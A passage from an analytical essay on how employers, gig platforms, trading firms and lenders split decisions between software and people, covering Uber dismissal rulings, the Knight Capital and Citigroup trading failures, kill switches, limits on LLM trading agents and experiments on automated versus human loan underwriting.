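Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. 30-day retention rose almost as much as job starts, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those interviewed by a human. The recruiters hired more people without a visible loss of quality. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* also reports no significant difference between the groups in how often the employer dismissed them.

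This is fairly strong evidence against one reason for keeping people in the process, that an interviewer learns things from an applicant that a machine can't. At least for these jobs, the AI collected equally useful information. The experiment can't show whether the AI would also have chosen well, because people made the final choice. Leaving that choice to people took time, since recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical faults also disrupted roughly 7% of the AI interviews.

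### What Uber's reviewers did

The dispute over dismissal has been about whether a person decided at all. A group of London drivers, helped by their union, took Uber and a rival, Ola, to court in the Netherlands. Four of them had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud and argued that software alone had dismissed them, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out the procedure the company described:

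1. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud.
2. Two employees on Uber's risk team reviewed the case.
3. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud.

On paper, Uber's process required two people to sign off. A lower court accepted that people had been involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned its ruling and held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. The court found that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

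The court wanted evidence that the reviewers could change the outcome and sometimes did. Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions. TaxiPoint reports that the team worked in Krakow and had no contact with the three drivers, and that Uber did not make the team's qualifications clear. The court also had no examples of the team talking to a driver after a first warning and basing its decision on that conversation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

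In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Uber had proved only that its reviewers had formal authority, whereas the legal test is closer to real authority. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, cites European guidelines that require the person to be both authorized and competent to change the decision.

The Ola case concerned scores and pay, not dismissal. In 2021 the lower court treated Ola's system of penalties and deductions, which docked drivers for rides it classified as invalid, differently from most of the company's other algorithms (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On appeal, the drivers won access to more information, including about Ola's fraud scores. The appeal court required both companies to disclose the main factors behind automated decisions and the weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. It rejected the argument that trade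 secrets justified withholding everything.

Metikoš points out that the court granted this right to an explanation only for fully automated decisions. This gives companies an awkward incentive, because a company that adds a competent reviewer may owe the driver less of an explanation, even if the algorithm still has the most influence on the result.

### A suspension is a decision too

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and the Board says the company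 has since stopped the violations.

Uber disputes part of this account. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it had never automated permanent deactivation and that the temporary suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

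Uber has some reason to automate brief suspensions, because fraud can continue while a reviewer reads the file and the company can restore an account in seconds. But the driver earns nothing through Uber while suspended, and restoring the account doesn't bring back that income. An organization that automates whatever it can easily reverse will tend to consider its own effort and overlook other people's losses. Compensating drivers for mistaken suspensions would fix part of this and give the company a reason to make fewer of them.

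Mistaken deactivations seem to be common on gig platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, said the company later cleared them. The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true rate could well be lower.

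### New rules in Europe, and a veto in California

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and this rule covers the temporary blocks at issue in the Uber fine. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists these rights among the main changes.

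The directive also addresses reviewers' fear of disagreeing with the software. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. When a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. These rules remove a couple of the usual reasons reviewers do not think hard about each case, though they do not guarantee that reviewers will.

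A directive has to be written into national law before workers can fully rely on it, and most governments are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. According to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and for now most of them depend on the older data protection law.

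US states have found it harder to pass such rules. In 2025 California's legislature approved the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying its restrictions were too broad. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed a wider bill in March 2025 that would have regulated high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring.

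### Fairness, liability and the manager's own team

Applicants don't seem to mind being interviewed by a machine. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was available sooner. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), applicants in the AI and human groups also rated the interview similarly, although they found the AI less natural. Applicants might still mind being rejected by a machine, and employers often say that applicants want a person to judge them. The experiment offers little evidence about this because a recruiter always made the decision.

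The Uber drivers complained more specifically that Uber had accused them of fraud and nobody had listened to their side. A more accurate fraud detector would wrongly accuse fewer drivers, but those it did wrongly accuse would have just as much reason to want a hearing.

Discrimination law gives employers another motive to have a person make the final choice, but human sign-off protects them less than it seems to. A court can generally hold an employer responsible for a discriminatory hiring process whether a manager or a program made the choice. Having people in the process also doesn't reliably prevent unequal results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarizes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that used a seven-stage, partly automated process between 2017 and 2022. Across about 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies, the overall results looked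 equal, but there were disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one group. An auditor can find such patterns because the process leaves records, whereas a manager's dislike of an applicant usually goes unrecorded. This is one reason some employers may feel safer than they should when a manager decides.

Managers also want to choose their own teams. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) notes that managers may have preferences that don't align with the firm's interests. Such a preference could explain an exception that brings in a worse worker, but so could an honest mistake. Hoffman and colleagues can't distinguish the two with their data, and most employers can't either.

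### If the test is better, why ask the manager?

A firm could have good reasons to let managers choose whom to hire even if it accepts that its test picks better workers than they do. A manager who has chosen someone may work harder to make the appointment succeed, for much the same reason that the employee in Athey and her co-authors' model does more research when in charge. The test also predicts only what the firm has measured, and a team may need something else, such as someone who gets on with a difficult customer or can calm two colleagues who aren't speaking.

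The most serious argument for leaving the final choice to a person is that a test repeats its errors wherever it is used. A prejudiced manager can keep an applicant out of one job, but if 131 locations use the same test and it underrates people who took time out to care for a parent, those people may lose their chance at all 131. Managers who disagree with the test, and with each other, give such applicants another chance. Some of their exceptions will be bad, but like early price overrides, they give the firm data on people with low scores that it would otherwise lack.

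One reply is that these arguments justify some discretion, but much less than managers usually have. A firm could allow each manager a few exceptions a year, ask for a written reason, and check how those workers do. Managers whose exceptions turn out well could get more. To learn about low scorers, the firm could hire a few at random, which would give cleaner evidence than a manager's hunches. To keep managers motivated, it could let them choose freely among applicants with green ratings. They would still pick their own teams, and the firm would keep most of the benefit of the test. This reply seems right for routine jobs with plenty of data.

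It works less well for dismissal. A driver accused of taking a needless detour may know that the police had closed the road, but fraud software that uses only the route and the fare can't account for the closure. Asking the driver takes little effort compared with the harm of a mistake. Uber deactivated 126 drivers for low ratings in a year and could have interviewed each of them for a tiny fraction of the fine, although suspected fraud probably produces many more cases.

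Gathering a driver's explanation may soon not require a person. A voice agent that can interview tens of thousands of job applicants could also ask a driver about a detour and check the answer against traffic reports. If it weighed the explanation as well as Uber's risk team would, the remaining reasons for a human decision would be the driver's claim to have another person accountable for the decision and, in countries that have implemented the directive, the law.

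## Trading firms: software trades and people stop it

Trading firms face little of the pressure that leads employers to keep a person in charge of dismissals, because nobody claims a right to trade shares with a human. They also have far less time to review each decision, since their software can send thousands of orders before an employee has read the first one. Trading firms have automated individual decisions more completely than retailers or employers have, but people still design the strategies, set the limits and stop the system.

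### From the trading floor to the server

*Constructing Envelopes*, by Marti, Lawrence and Steele, reports that until about 2000, algorithms helped price American securities and match orders, but only people on trading floors placed the orders. As many as 2,000 traders worked there at once. Small start-ups then took up high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells at great speed, and by 2009 it accounted for more than 60% of transactions on US stock markets. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says in its guidance *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception in the EU.

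The fastest trading programs respond to market changes within millionths of a second (Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*). Nobody can approve orders at that pace, so a firm that required a person to approve each one would have to give up this kind of trading.

The executives whom Beunza and colleagues interviewed in 2011 described what traders still did. Some traders, like the "anti-traders", wound down positions when something went wrong. Others kept adjusting the weight the program gave each input, or shut models down when market data arrived late. Stopping was fairly routine, since an exchange or another counterparty had a technical failure several times a month, according to one executive.

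Traders also relied on soft information when deciding whether to stop the software. A model built on past prices can detect a sudden 3% fall but not the news behind it, so traders asked around. One executive called friends at banks to find out whether they were still trading, and cared much less whether they were buying or selling. Even with these conversations, people were not reliable judges of a crisis. The same executive admitted that, without a news announcement, a sudden drop would normally look like a typing error that would soon correct itself.

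The firm with the anti-traders also protected its secrets by dividing knowledge of its models among its researchers, so that only one or two people could see all of them. This makes theft harder, but it leaves very few people who can work out what the whole system is doing when it goes wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, could have disconnected its software at any moment on the morning of 1 August 2012. It took 45 minutes to do so and lost more than $460 million. The fault dated back years, according to the US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

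Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

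| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system began to email staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opened. Seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, because nothing told it that the customers' orders were full. |
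| Just after the opening | Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where it came from. |
| The following minutes | Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped sending the orders. |

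In trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. The trades also disrupted the market for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

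Knight's main risk monitor showed positions after the trades had happened and relied entirely on someone watching it. It issued no alerts, did not show position limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight did already have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

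If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second and $700 million within five minutes, though the real rate was surely uneven. Even if an employee had disconnected the system within five minutes, Knight would probably still have had a very large loss. Its staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was running.

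People could have prevented the disaster before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC points out that a second technician might have spotted the missed server, and that someone might have found the fault by following up the emails, which staff had an hour and a half to do. After the market opened, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small.

### Tyler Capital stops software that works

Tyler Capital, a London firm with a staff of about 50, switched off its trading software in February 2017 although nothing was wrong with it. The firm's machine-learning system comes up with its own strategies and trades futures from a server next to an exchange's computers near Chicago. A ship dragging its anchor had cut both of the transatlantic cables through which Tyler's staff watched the system. The software could have kept trading, but the staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely.

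According to Min and Borch, who had access to the firm's incident reports, staff learned of the lost connection from an automatic alert. The head of trading took charge, following a procedure the firm had written in advance, and turned to the exchange's manual monitoring tool. It was slightly slower than the lost connection, so he decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch. The connection came back about twelve hours later, and staff checked every order before relying on it again.

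Firms routinely use a kill switch when their losses mount. Tyler used one because its staff could no longer see properly what the system was doing. They could still stop it, but controllability requires being able to do both.

The decision took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, which seems right, since Tyler's software was behaving normally and its staff had time to deliberate. But at Knight's average rate, 30 minutes would have produced about $4.4 billion in unwanted positions. Tyler had an interest in looking careful, and it agreed to be named in the study. But Min and Borch checked its account against documents and their own observations, and concluded that it had done more than most competitors to make its operations reliable. In Tyler's position, other firms would probably have stopped later or kept trading.

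### When everyone stops at once

A firm that stops its trading software can protect itself but harm the market. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, falling US share prices wiped out about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes. According to the official investigation on which Min and Borch draw, a mutual fund's program began to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth $4.1 billion. Other firms' high-speed programs sold whenever a build-up of sell orders suggested that prices would fall. Their selling pushed prices down and set off more selling, and some shares traded for a penny.

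Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data fell behind, by more than 20 seconds on average for several stocks. Many firms compare these data with the faster feeds they buy directly from exchanges, and their systems automatically stop trading if the two differ. The delay triggered these stops when buyers were scarce.

Each firm had good reason to do this, because trading on wrong prices is reckless. Min and Borch argue that prudent withdrawals by individual firms can make a crash worse. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, can have the same effect. Suppose one fund's order sells at $98 and pushes the price down to $97. That triggers a second fund's order, which pushes the price to $96 and triggers a third. Each fund has limited its own loss, but together they have caused much of the fall, and none could see the others' orders in advance.

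US regulators concluded that the pauses over inconsistent data did not play a dominant role in the 2010 event, while later work that Min and Borch cite treats the delayed data as a critical part of it. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, and it limits what a firm's own kill switch can achieve.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures were trading, then halted trading for five seconds, and prices recovered afterwards. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening, so the halt probably worked by interrupting the feedback between programs. It also stopped all buyers and sellers at once, whereas a firm that withdraws removes only its own orders. Earlier halts on the New York Stock Exchange had not helped, perhaps because trading continued elsewhere.

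Min and Borch suggest tightening the duties of market makers, firms that get privileges from an exchange in return for continually offering to buy and sell. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange required those in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and another exchange excused them during extreme volatility. A stricter duty would keep buyers in a falling market but conflict with a firm's need to stop a system it can't monitor. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the two.

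### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office made a typing error, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. One of the fund managers interviewed in 2011 had been sure that a flash crash couldn't happen in Europe, because European exchanges interrupt trading when prices jump. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, traces the trader's order through the bank's systems.

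The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the quantity by a reference price. The price feed was down and the system had used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

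| What stood in the way | Who or what decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that a trader could dismiss | The trader | None |
| Fixed limits on the size of each order | Software | Blocked $248 billion |
| A final confirmation box displaying $196 billion | The trader | None |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Software | Blocked $7 billion |
| Controls on orders already trading | Software | Suspended $163 billion |
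| Cancellation after 14 minutes | The trader | Stopped everything that remained |

The warnings came in a single pop-up with 711 lines, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were for soft blocks, and one click dismissed them all. The pop-up included a warning about the total value of the order, but without the price feed it couldn't show the amount.

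Automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or about 94% of the order. Another program limited the damage from the rest by selling it in small pieces spread over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled. But no automatic control would have stopped the last 42 orders, worth about $25 billion. At 9:07 the trader noticed that the bank's risk system showed a large and growing negative position instead of a positive one, traced the error and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10.

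The monitoring staff did worse than the trader. The usual monitoring desk had passed its duties to another desk that morning because staff were on leave. The replacements did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were phoning round the bank and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

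Citigroup lost $48 million, and regulators fined it £61.6 million, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. The bank could have prevented this with a hard limit on an order's total value. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, but London got one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. A control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far was also too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in the turbulent market of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

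### What the rules require

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to exchanges to have controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders and keep the firm within preset financial limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule already applied to Knight, whose chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the disaster. He had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and had not noticed the difference. A more careful certification would probably not have helped without better controls.

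Besides a kill switch for unexecuted orders, EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to impose five kinds of limit before an order leaves the firm:

- how far its price may be from the market price;
- how much it may be worth;
- how many shares or contracts it may cover;
- how many messages the firm may send to the exchange;
- how often a strategy may repeat itself automatically.

The last two are aimed at runaway programs like Knight's. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European regulators reviewed firms' use of such limits in 2024 and found that practice varied and was not always robust. ESMA therefore set out its expectations in a briefing in February 2026. Firms must have hard blocks, and a trader should not be able to get round one by changing the limit or splitting the order. Any change to a hard block should involve the risk and compliance departments. ESMA also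 recommends soft blocks, and suggests that dismissing one should take a deliberate step, such as typing the order in again. Such a step would have made Citigroup's 711 warnings, which could be dismissed with one click, much harder to dismiss.

Some firms have a trader authorize orders, but ESMA says this does not exempt them from the rules on algorithmic trading. If software determined the price, timing or size of an order, the firm needs the automatic limits as well. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must also be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted when announcing it, but it sets out what national regulators should look for.

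The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its human oversight requirement for such systems does not apply. ESMA's main concern about AI in trading is that many small adjustments may make a system behave quite differently from the version the firm tested.

### AI agents with trading accounts

AI agents built on language models have begun to trade, and their designers face the same choice between people and fixed limits. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that most institutions will have agents prepare orders rather than start large trades on their own. Smaller projects vary much more. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents, describes one that trades at regular intervals without human approval. In another agent, fixed rules must approve a trade before the language model sees it, and the model, much like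 an anti-trader, can only reject it.

The largest record comes from a company that built two fleets of agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for three weeks, and then several hundred newer agents that mostly used simulated money. Users chose settings such as risk and trading frequency, and could also write instructions. In the second fleet, the typical agent borrowed enough to make its bet five times the size of its stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. The company prompted agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position at a loss. Agents stated the figure in 45% of cases but still chose bets of the same size.

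Positions set to follow price trends at the highest trading frequency made up about 11% of all positions but 62% of those the exchange forcibly closed. The exchange forcibly closed none of the 411 trend-following positions at lower frequencies. Users chose their own settings, so this doesn't prove that the settings caused the losses. But it fits the researchers' conclusion that a firm should put its limits where orders leave the system and not rely on instructions to the model. Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. The company also replayed 416 trading situations with several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, so a better model might not have solved the problem.

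A fixed limit can cap the size of a bet, but it can't screen out a strategy that makes no sense. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this difference with a personal agent that trades simulated money at live prices and proposes changes to its own trading rules every night. For two and a half weeks, a person had to approve each change. The operator approved four and rejected two because of a disagreement with the agent about the market, though both had passed every automatic check. For the next five weeks, changes took effect as soon as they passed the checks. The agent made 56 changes, and the checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules it had added, typically after eight days.

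The study covers one operator with one account and does not establish that the operator's choices made more money than the agent's. But it does show how much a person may want to change after every automatic check has passed. The operator also missed that four strategies spent days in draft form with their stop-loss rules inactive, while every screen displayed the strategies as normal. Zhang and Li addressed this by adding a label to show that nobody was monitoring them.

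Two of AllPath's limits protect the operator's authority as well as the account. The agent can't give itself permission to trade without approval, and if the account loses more than a set amount, the agent again needs human approval for its rule changes. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, also calls for limits that a model cannot bypass, but warns that checking each order must not slow trading too much.

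### Seconds for software, minutes for people

More accurate trading software would not have helped Knight, whose router made no predictions, or Citigroup, where a person made the mistake. Tyler Capital stopped a system that was working. These firms kept the authority to stop their systems because they needed control over them. A system they couldn't monitor or halt might ruin them, and nobody can simply undo a completed trade. Managers in retail and hiring mostly kept decisions for other reasons.

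People are nevertheless badly suited to responding first. Knight's staff made the fault worse, and Citigroup's monitoring staff looked in the news for the cause of the crash. Automatic limits have to act in the first seconds, and people are more useful over the following minutes and hours. They can find the cause, deal with whatever the limits let through, and decide when it is safe to start again.

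People also set automatic limits in advance, possibly in different conditions from those in which the limits apply. A limit that is too loose fails, as Citigroup's price control did, while one that is too tight blocks good trades and may take a firm out of the market when others need it to stay. The people who set the limits therefore have much of the authority over a trading system, and ESMA has good reason to want traders not to change hard blocks on their own.

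AI could take over some of the work people still do here. Reading 97 emails or 711 warnings and noticing that something is wrong takes attention more than judgement, and software can keep watch when staff are on leave. A firm could let monitoring software halt trading but not restart it or raise a limit. A false alarm would still lose the firm some business and could remove buyers from a falling market, but it would not leave the firm with billions of dollars of shares it didn't mean to buy.

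## Lending: automatic approval, human exceptions

Lenders have more time to decide than trading firms. A mortgage applicant can wait a day for an answer, so a bank could have an employee read every file. Many lenders instead let software decide the ordinary applications and send the rest to employees. They involve people for three main reasons: the model may lack information, a refused borrower may have a right to an explanation and an appeal, and a single large loan may do serious damage if it goes wrong.

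### The path of an application

*Automated underwriting* means using software to assess a loan application and to make or recommend the decision. A request for a personal loan typically goes through these steps:

1. Software fetches the applicant's credit report and checks their identity and income.
2. Fixed rules remove applications that the lender will not consider, such as those from people with a very recent bankruptcy.
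3. A model estimates the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed.
4. The software compares this estimate with two cut-offs. It approves the safest applications, refuses the riskiest, and refers those in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk.
5. If the answer is yes, the software sets the interest rate and the maximum amount.
6. The lender tells the applicant the result and records how the loan performs, which later helps it to improve the model.

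People usually remain in five places.

| Decision | What people do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline applications | An underwriter asks for documents or calls the applicant | More information could change the answer |
| Refusals | Staff look again if the applicant objects | The applicant's rights |
| Large loans | A senior officer or a committee decides | One default would be very expensive |
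| Exceptions to policy | A manager approves a loan that breaks a rule | The rule may not suit this borrower |
| Changes to the model | Specialists test the change and a committee approves it | A mistake would affect every later application |

Borderline cases are worth sending to a person because new information is most likely to change those decisions. Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,500 if the borrower repays and loses it $10,000 if the borrower defaults. The bank breaks even when the probability of default is 1,500/11,500, or about 13%. An applicant at that level is worth almost nothing to the bank. If a phone call could separate such applicants into half with a 5% risk and half with a 21% risk, the bank would lend only to the safer half, at an expected profit of $925 each, so the call would be worth about $460 per applicant. For applicants with an average risk of 2%, a call that separated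 those at 1% from those at 3% would be worth nothing, since the bank would lend to all of them anyway.

This reasoning assumes that the underwriter can find information the model didn't have, which won't happen if the underwriter only rereads the same credit report.

### When a mortgage system says "refer"

In the United States, most mortgage applications go through software owned by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used one of the two systems for around two thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023, including many they did not sell directly to either company.

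Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, returns "Refer with Caution" rather than a refusal when an application doesn't meet its criteria. The lender can then have an underwriter assess the file by hand, under separate rules that are stricter in some respects, or look for another type of loan that suits the borrower. Freddie Mac's system returns "Accept" or "Caution" and works in much the same way. A favourable result isn't final either, because the lender still has to check that the income and other details in the application are true.

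A referral can still become a refusal, because some lenders don't offer manual underwriting. They avoid it because assessing a file by hand takes much longer and exposes them to more liability for their own judgement than approving a loan through the system. At these lenders, the software's referral is in effect a refusal, although the lender keeps formal authority over the decision. The applicant may get a different answer from another lender, if they know that this is possible.

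### Underwriters against an equation

The best evidence on whether underwriters add anything comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships went through this process and led to roughly 140,000 loans.

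The automated system was fairly simple. According to Jansen and colleagues, it put the borrower's characteristics into an equation the lender had estimated by regression, a standard statistical method. The underwriters used a printed guideline to place each borrower in a risk tier, then charged the rate for that tier.

| Machine's loans compared with the underwriters' | All loans | Loans just under the limit of 125% of the car's value |
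|---|---|---|
| Profit per $100 invested | $2.70 higher (underwriters: $26.40) | $7.50 higher (underwriters: $26.90) |
| Share of borrowers who defaulted | 1.6 percentage points lower | 8 points lower after three years |

The machine also charged an average of 0.44 percentage points more. About two fifths of the loans were still running when the study ended, so the researchers estimated their eventual profit. But for the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the machine's advantage was almost the same, at $2.50 per $100.

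The last column of the table suggests why the underwriters did worse. The lender treated loans worth more than 125% of the car's value as high-risk and required an exception and a higher rate for them. It also had to outbid other lenders for each loan. An underwriter who wanted to win business could therefore follow the rule and still offer an attractive rate to a risky borrower whose loan came to 124.9% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters' loans were unusually common just below the limit, and that these borrowers had worse credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies.

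Incentives were probably not the whole explanation. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that the underwriters did much worse than the machine as loans became riskier and more complicated. At this lender, the usual division of labour, in which software takes the easy files and people take the hard ones, would give people the loans that the machine handled better.

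The experiment is a limited test of human judgement. The guideline held underwriters to coarse tiers, while the machine could fine-tune the rate for each borrower, so the guideline may explain part of the gap. Higher profit per dollar also may not mean higher total profit, because a lender that charges more may make fewer loans. The borrowers were risky, paying about 19% interest on average and defaulting nearly a quarter of the time, so the result may not apply to mortgages or business loans.

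### A slider for the credit manager

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found a case where people did add something. They studied 428 companies that lend to other businesses by selling them goods and letting them pay later. All of the companies used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and used that prediction to recommend a credit line, the most the seller should let the customer owe.

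Before the experiment, credit managers saw a single recommended figure. Depending on their employer, they had to follow it strictly, could make small changes, or needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies got a slider that let them move the figure up or down, with instructions to use it if they had private information about the customer. Neither group knew about the experiment.

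The companies with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers the model rated as less safe. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more at these companies than at the others. The benefit depended heavily on the type of customer.

| Customers | Payment record with the slider, compared with the model alone |
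|---|---|
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference |
| Private companies with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Private companies without social media accounts | Better |
| Customers that many sellers competed for | Worse |

A model can find little information about private companies without social media accounts, but a supplier may talk to them every week. One customer had told its supplier that it would "eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. A credit manager who has dealt with the customer can probably judge how seriously to take such soft information. Credit managers also departed further from the model for newer customers. Suppliers told the researchers that they investigate new customers carefully, whereas the model has few past payments to learn from. Buyers at the car-parts retailer had a similar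 advantage with new products.

Managers may have accepted some late payments from customers with many potential suppliers to win their business, which would explain the apparent failure with that group. The model could not make this trade-off because its designers had trained it only to predict payment. Sales orders rose much more at companies with the slider, but the order figures cover each seller as a whole, so the extra orders may have come from other customers.

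Costello and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their study. Two months is a short time to judge a loan. The platform did not record how managers moved the slider, so the researchers inferred it from what the companies lent. They had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare, although they based the choice on earlier theory and checked it with a machine-learning method. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

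The two experiments' results may differ because people had different information about the borrowers. The car lender bought its loans through dealerships, and its underwriters probably knew little about a borrower beyond the file. The credit managers dealt directly with their customers. It seems likely that people improve on a credit model when they have a separate source of information, and that merely giving them the difficult cases does not help.

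A better model could remove much of this advantage. Having a social media account was enough to make the human contribution undetectable, even with 2018 technology. Newer systems can read a company's website, bank transactions and correspondence if they have access. Humans would still have an advantage in gathering information that nobody has written down, but an AI agent could collect some of that by calling the customer.

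### Why large banks make less use of soft information

The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 2002 that the structure of a bank affects what its staff bother to find out. Suppose a loan officer visits a bakery and concludes that the owner is careful and honest. At a small bank, the officer may be able to approve the loan herself. At a large one, someone three levels above her may make the decision, and that person has never met the baker and can't verify her impression. If her superiors are likely to ignore it, she has little reason to make the visit. The large bank therefore collects less of this soft information and relies on accounts and credit scores.

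The argument works the other way for hard information, such as audited accounts. A loan officer in a large bank can pass those up the hierarchy, and she has good reason to collect them because a strong case may win her branch more money to lend. Stein therefore expected small banks to have an advantage in lending to borrowers like the baker, and large banks in lending to borrowers that keep good records. His reasoning resembles the model by Athey and her co-authors, in which an employee with authority does more research.

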